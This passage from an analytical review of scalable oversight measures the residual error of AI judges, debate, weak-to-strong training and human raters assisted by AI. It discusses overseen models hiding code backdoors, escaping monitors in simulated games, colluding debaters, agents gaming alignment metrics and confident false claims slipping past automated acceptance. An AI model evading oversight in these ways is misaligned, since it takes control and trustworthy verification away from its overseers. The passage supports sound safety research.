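| RM-Bench | 50% | 82.4% | 92.8% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 73.7% | 85.2% (Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B) |

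The residual error on JudgeBench fell from about 26% to about 15% in roughly a year, although the two papers may not have used exactly the same test setup. The error on RewardBench 2 barely changed. JudgeBench seems considerably harder, even though the remaining errors on the two benchmarks are similar in size. A judge compares two answers on JudgeBench but chooses among four on RewardBench 2, which gives it three chances to be misled. If each wrong answer independently had the same chance of beating the correct one, a 16% error on RewardBench 2 would correspond to an error of under 6% on pairs.

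The improvement on RM-Bench may be less impressive than it looks. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 model judges compare pairs of answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. For several judges, a weighted combination of these comparisons predicted the correct choice on RM-Bench pairs almost perfectly, which the paper attributes to clear differences in style between the answers. A reward model might learn the same pattern and score well without getting better at checking content.

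Error rates on RewardBench 2 vary widely by category. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues list was right on 98.4% of questions about whether an answer stays on topic and 96.7% of those about safety, but on only 77.6% in mathematics and 66.3% in precise instruction following. The last category includes constraints like "Answer without the letter u", which a few lines of code can check perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in mathematics (89.8%) but worse on instructions (61.9%), and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9% on instructions.

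Some of this contrast comes from how Malik and colleagues built the test. They produced the off-topic answers by having a model rewrite the question slightly, which may leave obvious traces. But Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. When two of their judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer. Model judges seem good at recognising what kind of answer they are given and much worse at checking whether it is right.

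A judge can disagree with a reference label without making an error, because it may give more weight to brevity, for example, than the labeller did. Cao and colleagues compared 21 judges with the labels in 17 datasets, and most of those labels record which answer a person or model preferred. On average, the judges agreed with the labels on 66.5% of pairs. The researchers then kept each judge's verdicts on the separate qualities of an answer, but learned new weights for those qualities from part of the labelled data. Agreement on the rest rose to 72.0%. The choice of weights therefore explains about 5.5 of the 33.5 percentage points of disagreement, and the test does not identify the cause of the other 28.

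A developer also can't pick a reward model by its benchmark rank alone. Malik and colleagues trained models against several reward models and found that performance could drop significantly when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained.

### Plans and proofs

Judging a long piece of work is harder than picking between short answers. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six model judges on plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools, for example to handle an IT request. The judges scored each plan as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program that had the correct plan gave the reference scores.

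When requests were vague and the judges couldn't see the correct plan, the alignment of all six judges with the program was between 77% and 82%, though they ranged from a model with 20 billion parameters to the largest commercial ones. Using a bigger judge hardly helped, and asking the judge to reason step by step added at most 0.3 points. Detailed scoring instructions added up to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and overseen model, but for another they helped less, and they lowered alignment on the hard requests.

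This doesn't mean that the judges were wrong about a fifth of the time. Alignment measures how close the scores are, and the program can give scores that the judges can't. If a plan includes three of the four necessary tools, the program gives 0.75 for coverage, and a judge is off by 0.25 whether it answers 0.5 or 1. The program also disagreed with human reviewers on 7.3% of the scores in a sample of 120 hard cases. The true residual error could be well below 20%, but Verma and colleagues show that it increases as requests become vaguer, and 1.5 times as fast when the judge has no correct plan to look at.

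Two of the strongest judges did worse overall when given the correct plan. Alignment fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these judges relied too heavily on that plan. This explanation seems incomplete. There is often more than one good way to carry out a request, but a score based on matching one correct plan should, if anything, favour a judge that copies it.

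Mathematical proofs leave less room for taste, and experts still don't always agree on them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, producing 48 flawed solutions. Two experts then graded each solution from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. (This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.)

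None of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the expert grades that well. They had more success with a method in which a model writes a justification for every possible grade and then repeatedly rates how fair each one is, spending most of its attempts on the promising grades. This method's kappa was 26.4% higher than that of an earlier automatic grader. The 48 solutions cover only six problems, so the exact figures could easily change on another exam.

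Some of the remaining error in proof checking is random. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four smaller open models with two frontier models on human-graded proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Better prompts closed much of the gap, so these models evidently had mathematical ability that ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

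AI judges appear to do worse on research-level proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, in several simple set-ups, failed to detect the flawed statements in 10 invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to 11 valid ones. These failures recurred in repeated trials, so a majority vote wouldn't have fixed them. An agent that checked every step strictly found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones. That is a big improvement, but a sample of 10 invalid proofs is so small that the result is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 26%. One of the three false rejections occurred because the proof didn't state an assumption that specialists take for granted.

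### Debate with model judges

In a debate, the judge sees the case for both answers before deciding. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known large test of debate with model judges. It used weaker models as judges in place of people, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which they hear from a single adviser. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate improved accuracy when only the debaters could read the text, and gave mixed results on other tasks.

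The mixed results matter more for scalable oversight, since a hidden text is an unusually easy handicap for a judge to overcome.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran a similar experiment with a wider range of judges. Two debaters argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and the judge then chose a winner. More capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions, including one about common misconceptions and one about stories that the judge couldn't read. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, the judge's ability made little difference. More capable debaters did not win more often against the judge, which Engels and colleagues say is expected when the two debaters are equally strong.

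This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge might remain useful as debaters improve. But the debaters in these experiments followed instructions to attack each other's arguments. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, or be better at defending some positions whether or not they are true. Results for human judges differ enough to need separate treatment.

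### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, the weak model's errors enter the training data and the question is how many of them the strong model picks up. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, who introduced the approach in 2023 in *Weak-to-strong generalization*, measured this with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy)

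The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels. The strong ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels instead. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of questions, the student reaches 78% and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6, so the student recovered 60% of the improvement over its teacher that correct labels would have given it. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

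Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels usually outperformed the weaker model. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, and also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, it performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Training on the weak labels alone left a large part of the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

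PGR is a poor guide to how much error remains. The student in the example is still wrong on 22% of questions. It would be wrong on 10% even with perfect labels, so the weak labels account for 12 points. If the teacher were at 88% and the student at 89.8%, with the same ceiling of 90%, the PGR would be high, at 0.9, but the student would be less than two points more accurate than the teacher and still wrong on 10.2% of questions. A one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would change this PGR by 0.5, compared with about 0.03 in the first example.

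PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. The student that is wrong on 22% of questions could be making scattered mistakes of its own, or it could be wrong only on questions that the teacher also got wrong. In the second case, it has learned more than half of the teacher's mistakes, and anyone who used the teacher to check the student's work would probably miss them. Researchers should therefore report the student's accuracy separately for questions the teacher got right and questions it got wrong.

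Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, it is an obvious target for automated research. Bowkis and colleagues list optimising alignment metrics among the early tasks for AI agents, citing 2026 work by Wen and colleagues as an example. They leave people to judge whether the agents have improved the underlying property or only the metric. An agent could raise PGR, for example, by finding a training method that suits the particular test questions. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the student's answers. A high PGR on a task with known answers supports using the method on a new task only if the weak labels there are wrong in similar ways. Anthropic hopes that models might generalise from easy problems with reliable labels to hard ones. This would avoid the bad labels but require the same kind of extrapolation.

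### How error grows with the capability gap

These error rates apply only to particular pairs of judge and overseen model. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate what happens as the overseen model becomes more capable relative to the judge. They had many pairs of models play four games in which a Guard oversees a Houdini that tries to defeat it.

They scored the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has a rating of G and the Houdini a rating of H, the Guard's chance of winning is

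1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard has a 50% chance of beating a Houdini with the same rating, and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines to show how skill in each game rises with general ability.

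| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's predicted success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden opponent through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot code with a hidden malicious function | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
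| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis stay almost level | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other results, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, so the judge has almost no useful information left.

The predictions allow for nested oversight, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger successor, as in recursive reward modelling. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each give a 51% chance overall. In the theoretical model of Engels and colleagues, extra steps raised the Guard's chances from about 5% to about 95% in some games. In games that favour the Houdini at equal ability, a single step was best. The figures in the table already use the best number of steps.

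These numbers are projections from the fitted lines, and there are good reasons not to read them as forecasts. For Backdoor Code, the projection fits poorly with the games that the models played. Even the strongest Houdinis did not get much more than half of their backdoors past the weakest Guards, far below the 90% that the table implies. More capable Houdinis were also better at writing a backdoor that worked but not at hiding it, so the steeper line partly reflects programming skill.

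The games are also simplified. Engels and colleagues told the models to play a deceptive role, and a model that learned deception in training may behave differently. In Wargames, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result depends on that model's judgement of what is plausible in fiction. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. The calculation treats the steps of nested oversight as independent, although a flaw that one model misses could easily carry over to the next.

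I would expect the direction to hold up better than the percentages, and there is some evidence for this outside games.

Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that worked without reference answers and accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a strong one. The same judge accepted 99.4% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but only 51.0% of those to the hardest quarter. If the worst figures applied to the same set of answers, the judge would accept a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, and training against it would make a model worse.

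A developer could easily overlook this decline, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers from both models. If the weak model is right half the time, the judge reduces the share of wrong answers from 50% of all its answers to 26% of the approved ones. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, the share falls only from 10% to 9.3%. The strong model's approved answers are much more accurate than the weak model's, but the judge barely improves them.

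## How much error remains when people judge with AI help

A person who judges with AI help may catch mistakes that the AI missed, but may also adopt mistakes they would have avoided alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. As *Confirmation bias* notes, the combination usually beat both when the person was better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Developers want scalable oversight for tasks of the second kind.

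### Critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes one of two OpenAI experiments that made critique a standard method. The researchers trained language models to criticise summaries and showed the critiques to human evaluators, who found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that people had written into summaries to mislead them. Nobody had a complete list of the naturally occurring flaws, so the experiment measured how much the critiques helped but not how much the evaluators still missed.

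*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also invented bugs, which can lead people to reject correct code. A critic that reports more possible bugs can therefore reduce false acceptances, but at the risk of more false rejections.

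People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer invented ones. Jain and colleagues count this as the team failing to outperform the AI. That seems a little harsh, because filtering out invented bugs saves engineers a lot of time. But people seem to have added little to the number of real bugs caught, and a missed bug is the more dangerous error if the overseen model is deliberately hiding bugs.

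If judging a critique is easier than writing one, then judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 annotators, most of whom labelled data for a living. They answered multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. At the critique stage, they saw two AI answers with the reasoning behind them before giving their own. At the next stage they also saw two AI critiques of those answers, and at the last stage two AI critiques of the critiques. The AI was Qwen2.5, with either 7 billion or 72 billion parameters.

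| Questions and AI model | Person alone | AI's answers | Person with AI answers | Person with critiques too | Person with critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 56.3% wrong | 53.9% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 45.3% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 56.3% | 36.7% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 34.4% |
| English, 7B | 65.6% | 47.7% | 40.6% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 28.1% |

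On mathematics with the smaller model, people were right 53.1% of the time at the critique stage, compared with 46.1% for the AI answers they were judging. Even if this improvement holds up, people were still wrong on nearly half of the questions. The sample is also small. All the human figures are multiples of 1/64, which fits one verdict on each of 64 questions, so 53.1% means 34 correct verdicts. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points in each direction, and the lead over the AI amounts to four or five questions. People were less accurate at the last stage than at the one before it in three of the four rows, but the smallest of these drops is a single question.

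Wen and colleagues compare each human verdict with the AI output the person was judging. A harder test compares the person with an AI that did the same job using the same kind of material. People did better than the AI in six of the eight possible comparisons and worse in the other two, both in English, by 2.3 and 3.9 points.

The researchers also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong probably reflected its most systematic errors. Without them, the annotators were more likely to see at least one correct answer, which makes the task much easier. In a separate test with AI judges, Qwen2.5 14B gave the correct answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers shown was right, but only 1.1% when both were wrong. People may be better at rejecting both answers, but we can learn little from the experiment about how they would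 do on questions that a model consistently gets wrong.

Extra effort accounts for much of the benefit of stacking critiques. When people judged answers and critiques written by other people, accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose from 66.3% for plain answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. A critique of a critique takes about five times as much work as an answer, counting the answers and critiques it builds on. When the same effort went into a majority vote instead, accuracy reached 81.8% for plain answers and 86.6% for critiques. Critiques of critiques therefore beat voting on critiques by four points on these questions, and by between zero and 2.6 points on the other four sets.

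### Debate and consultancy

The first tests of debate with human judges found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two in 2022, both using difficult questions about long passages. People who knew the passage argued for a correct and an incorrect answer, and judges who had not read all of it chose between them. A single round of arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either. Judges did improve when they simply received selected extracts from the passage.

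Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges couldn't read the story they were asked about, but the debaters could read and quote it. Judges were wrong 16% of the time after a debate and 26% of the time after consultancy, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers attributed 46% of the errors in debate to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of those in consultancy to consultants hiding the relevant evidence. More skilful debaters should make fewer such mistakes, whereas more skilful consultants should get better at hiding evidence.

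In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, again with a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were wrong 12% of the time after a debate, compared with 40% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were wrong 24% of the time after a debate and 52% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Stronger consultants made the judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right.

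The judge cannot read the story, which helps to explain these gains, because quotations can supply the missing information. A dishonest consultant can leave out the sentence that would settle the question, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. Debate then helps largely by finding the right extract, which fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that extracts were useful without any arguments.

Jain and colleagues conclude from the debate literature that judges benefit little when the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't, and that more rounds add nothing in that case. But withholding information from the judge isn't enough to make debate useful, since the judges in the 2022 experiments lacked most of the passage and debate still didn't help them.

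Consultancy is also too easy a baseline to beat. If the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees will be right only half the time, and almost any method can do better. In practice, a developer would ask the AI for the answer it thinks is correct, which researchers call open consultancy. If the AI gave the right answer for 90% of the stories when asked directly, a judge who always accepted its answer would be wrong on 10%, which is less than the 12% and 16% that remained after debate.

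That judge provides no oversight, and debate might still be much better at catching the AI's mistakes. But the gain over ordinary consultancy doesn't show that debate is better than just asking the AI. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported that its researchers knew of no public test in which any oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

### Knowledge that people had and models lacked

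The 2022 sandwiching study found that people with AI help beat both unaided people and the AI, without using debate. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and his co-authors, reanalysed the study's chat records to find out how. On the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what we would expect if participants had succeeded by cross-examining the AI. Participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each extra message went with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages, and the drop was 15%.

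Recchia and his co-authors suggest that participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the AI. This strategy can produce a high score without anyone noticing an AI mistake. People scored 57% unaided, so a participant could easily have known a quarter of the answers. If the AI was right on 66% of the rest, which was its accuracy in the stronger of the two baselines, that participant would score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.66 = 74.5%. The assisted participants averaged 75%.

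This doesn't prove that participants used the strategy. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning was useful. The pattern was also absent from the questions about stories, where people could look up quotations in the text.

If the explanation is right, though, the gain will disappear as models improve. The strategy works only on questions where the person has knowledge that the AI lacks. A newer model would have most of an ordinary participant's knowledge, so the person could contribute only the ability to spot bad arguments, which this experiment may not have tested.

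### When judges expect the AI to be right

Recchia and his co-authors then ran two experiments on questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They answered once alone and again after chatting with a GPT model. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

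Participants were wrong on 45% of the questions before the chat and 29% after it. They would have been wrong on only 25% if they had copied the model's direct answers, so using their own judgement added four percentage points of error.

Participants did much worse on the questions the model got wrong than the overall figure suggests. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, an error of 63%. The overall accuracy implies an error of about 18% on the questions where the model was right. Even the 72 correct answers overstate the participants' skill, because in 20 of those cases the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the chat.

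In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's statements or worked out the answer by combining those statements in different ways. This is real oversight, but it may not last, because a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently leaves fewer contradictions to find.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they started chatting. Their error rate was 27%, compared with 31% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did significantly better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with weak AI judges. When the overseen model chose which side to defend, adding an opponent gave no consistent advantage overall, but it helped when the model had chosen the wrong side.

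Perhaps the participants needed more time and better sources. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without using other AI systems. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

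The list of suggestions didn't help freelancers answer correctly, since those who had it were wrong on 27% of the questions and those who didn't were wrong on 26%. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the list did significantly worse. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have worked better.

More worryingly, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching online, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, where participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. *Confirmation bias* attributes this to people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. For example, if a wrong answer rests on five claims and four are true, someone who checks only those four will be reassured.

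A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and was also wrong on 27% of the questions. Two of the ten were right on 90% and 88%, better than all 106 assisted participants, and another two were right on only 50% and 58%. This comparison is weak evidence about the average effect of AI help because the group was so small. But it suggests that seeing the AI's answer moved everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's own, including that of people who could have done better without it.

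The spread of scores supports this interpretation. If someone has a 74% chance of getting each of 48 questions right, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The standard deviation was 4 points among people who saw only GPT-4's answers and 12 points in the unassisted group. The first group's spread is smaller than luck would produce, which suggests that its members tended to get the same questions right and wrong. If so, a majority vote among them would correct very few of their mistakes.

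The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation bias* cautions that these results apply only to the simple methods tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight more broadly. That seems right, since neither experiment included a full debate. The experiments do show that an oversight method has to work for judges who already know, or can guess, the overseen model's view. People checking whether a highly capable model is safe will rarely start out neutral.

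### Fact-checking and over-reliance

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) raises the related worry that human raters might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer along with a persuasive explanation, which would leave little point in involving them. Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's analysis cause this over-reliance.

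People and an AI rater judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. For each sentence, the AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, repeating the process up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict. The AI was wrong on 12.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 24.9% for individual people and 19.4% for a majority vote among about five of them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was wrong on 39.5% and the human majority on 28.7%.

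The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's analysis to separate groups of about 72 people each. The figures below are for individual verdicts on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | Wrong overall | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 32.7% | 28.7% | 38.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 26.7% | 20.7% | 36.0% |
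| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 30.2% | 14% | about 55%* |

*Calculated from the other two figures in the row and the AI's accuracy.

Showing the full analysis halved the error when the AI was right, but raised it from 38.5% to about 55% when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the small overall improvement was not statistically significant. At these rates, showing the full analysis would increase the overall error if the AI were right on less than about 53% of the sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, so a fairly small drop in its accuracy would be enough.

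Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A good quotation can still be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, in which people saw two full analyses arguing for opposite verdicts. This removed the over-reliance but also the benefit, and people were wrong on 35.1% of the sentences. They may have ignored the analyses, which together were twice as long as the material in any other version. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides.

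Paying people a bonus for accuracy did not make them rely less on the full analysis when it was wrong. A bonus may help when people are careless, but it gives them no reason to doubt an analysis that has already convinced them.

The best result came from letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and giving the other 280 to several people who saw quotations. Their majority verdict was wrong on 15.5% of those 280 sentences, and the combined system was wrong on 8.7% of all sentences. When the people had no help, the combined system was wrong on 10.7%. These two overall error rates are probably a little too low, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the errors.

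People never checked about three quarters of the remaining errors. The AI made roughly 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 were confident mistakes that the system accepted automatically, and they make up most of the roughly 167 errors that remained. Better assistance for the human raters can't reduce those 125. If an overseen model learned to make its false claims look well supported, getting them accepted automatically would be easier than persuading a panel of people.

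The benefit of assistance did not last. By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided error on the full set had fallen from 24.9% to 17.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full analysis with confidence scores made raters significantly less accurate. The group that produced the 8.7% result also included people from earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of that improvement. A developer who measures an assistant's effect once and relies on that figure for a year could easily end up using an assistant that makes raters less accurate.

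### Persuasion without an opponent

A judge may defer to an AI because it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of current models and skilled people. In text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, an AI or a human tried to change someone's view on a British policy issue. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

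The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and message length, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The number of claims mattered much more for persuasion than their accuracy. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

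This is evidence against consultancy, but it is much weaker evidence about debate, because each conversation had only one persuader and no opponent to point out the false claims. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both sides can also write at the same speed and length, so neither has the advantage that the AI had over people.

But debate depends on true arguments having an advantage. Balance doesn't give them one, and people in this experiment didn't provide it by themselves. The opponent would have to provide it by exposing false claims in a way the judge can recognise. This might be difficult if a claim takes one sentence to make and a paragraph to refute. Limiting the length of arguments could help, since it would leave fewer claims to check, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this with two sides.

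The experiment also doesn't provide an error rate for judges, because a person who changes their view on a policy has not necessarily made a mistake. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about political opinions, but it doesn't help with oversight because a judge's verdict may enter the training data within seconds, before the effect has had time to fade.

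### The measured errors side by side

The table gives the share of wrong verdicts in each experiment that measured it. It omits the 2022 debate experiments and the two OpenAI studies of critique because their main results were comparisons rather than shares of wrong verdicts.

| Experiment | Help for the human judge | Judge without AI help | AI alone | Judge with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | Debate | n/a | n/a | 16% |
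| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | Debate between AI models | 40% | n/a | 12% |
| Wen and colleagues, mathematics | Two answers from a 7B model | 56% | 54% | 47% |
| Wen and colleagues, mathematics | Two answers from a 72B model | 56% | 37% | 31% |
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | Chat with the AI | 45% | 25% | 31% |
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | Chat and arguments for both answers | 45% | 25% | 27% |
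| *Confirmation bias*, second experiment | AI answer, then web research | 27%* | 25% | 26% |
| *Confirmation bias*, second experiment | The same, with a list of things to look up | 27%* | 25% | 27% |
| Jain and colleagues, 280 difficult sentences | Search results and quotations | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Jain and colleagues, all 1,918 sentences | Quotations, with the AI deciding confident cases | 19%** | 12% | 9%** |

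*Ten people, with web research.
**Majority verdicts. The other rows are for individual judges.

Error rates can be usefully compared within a row, but mostly not between rows. The 12% error left after debate and the 26% left after web research don't show that debate is twice as good, because the debate judges could settle a question with one quotation, whereas the freelancers had to learn some law, surgery or Lojban. Judges who guess will also be right half the time when there are two options, but less often on exam questions with more. The mathematics rows leave out every question that the model always or never got right.

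The error also depends on how often the AI is right, which the researchers sometimes fixed in advance. In the first experiment of *Confirmation bias*, people were wrong about 18% of the time when the AI was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right half of the time, their error would be 40%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, their error would be 20%, which would make the oversight look much better even though the AI alone would be wrong only 5% of the time.

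## How to tell systematic errors from random ones

Extra votes remove random errors but not systematic ones, so it matters which kind a judge makes. To find out, researchers can ask the judge about the same items again, compare its errors with those of other judges, or train a predictor to guess where it will go wrong.

### Asking the same judge again

The simplest test is to have a judge assess every item twice, without showing it the first verdict. If the judge errs on 20% of items at random, it will be wrong both times on 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If it always errs on the same items, it will be wrong both times on 20%. Most judges fall somewhere in between, and the error correlation, φ (phi), measures where:

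φ = (share of items wrong both times − e²) / (e(1 − e))

Here e is the judge's error rate, and φ is 0 if the two sets of errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If a judge errs on 20% of items each time, and on 12% both times, φ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

Calculating φ requires reference answers, because a judge that never changes its verdict could be always right or consistently wrong.

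AI judges can also look more consistent than they are. Developers often run them at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, so asking the same question twice almost always produces the same verdict. To learn anything from repeating a question, researchers have to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as its wording or the order of the options.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer each question five times. It changed its answer on 37.9% of the questions, so chance clearly played a part. But knowing whether four of its answers were right was a good guide to the fifth, with an AUROC of 0.86. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.)

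In one of the datasets, the model judges whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious. It gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the items, and agreement among the five answers detected errors poorly (AUROC 0.56). A developer who treats repeated agreement as confidence will therefore miss the mistakes that a model makes every time.

### What a majority vote can remove

Suppose three judges each err on 20% of items, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

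3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Voting roughly halves the error, to 10.4%. Now suppose the judges share a misconception that makes all of them fail on 10% of items. For each judge to have the same 20% error rate as before, it must err on one in nine of the remaining items (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20). The majority is wrong on about 3.4% of those remaining items, so its total error is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.034 = 0.131

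or about 13.1%.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if all judges fail on the same 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% |

Adding more judges never brings the error in the last column below 10%. With three judges, the two columns differ by less than three percentage points, which a small test could easily miss.

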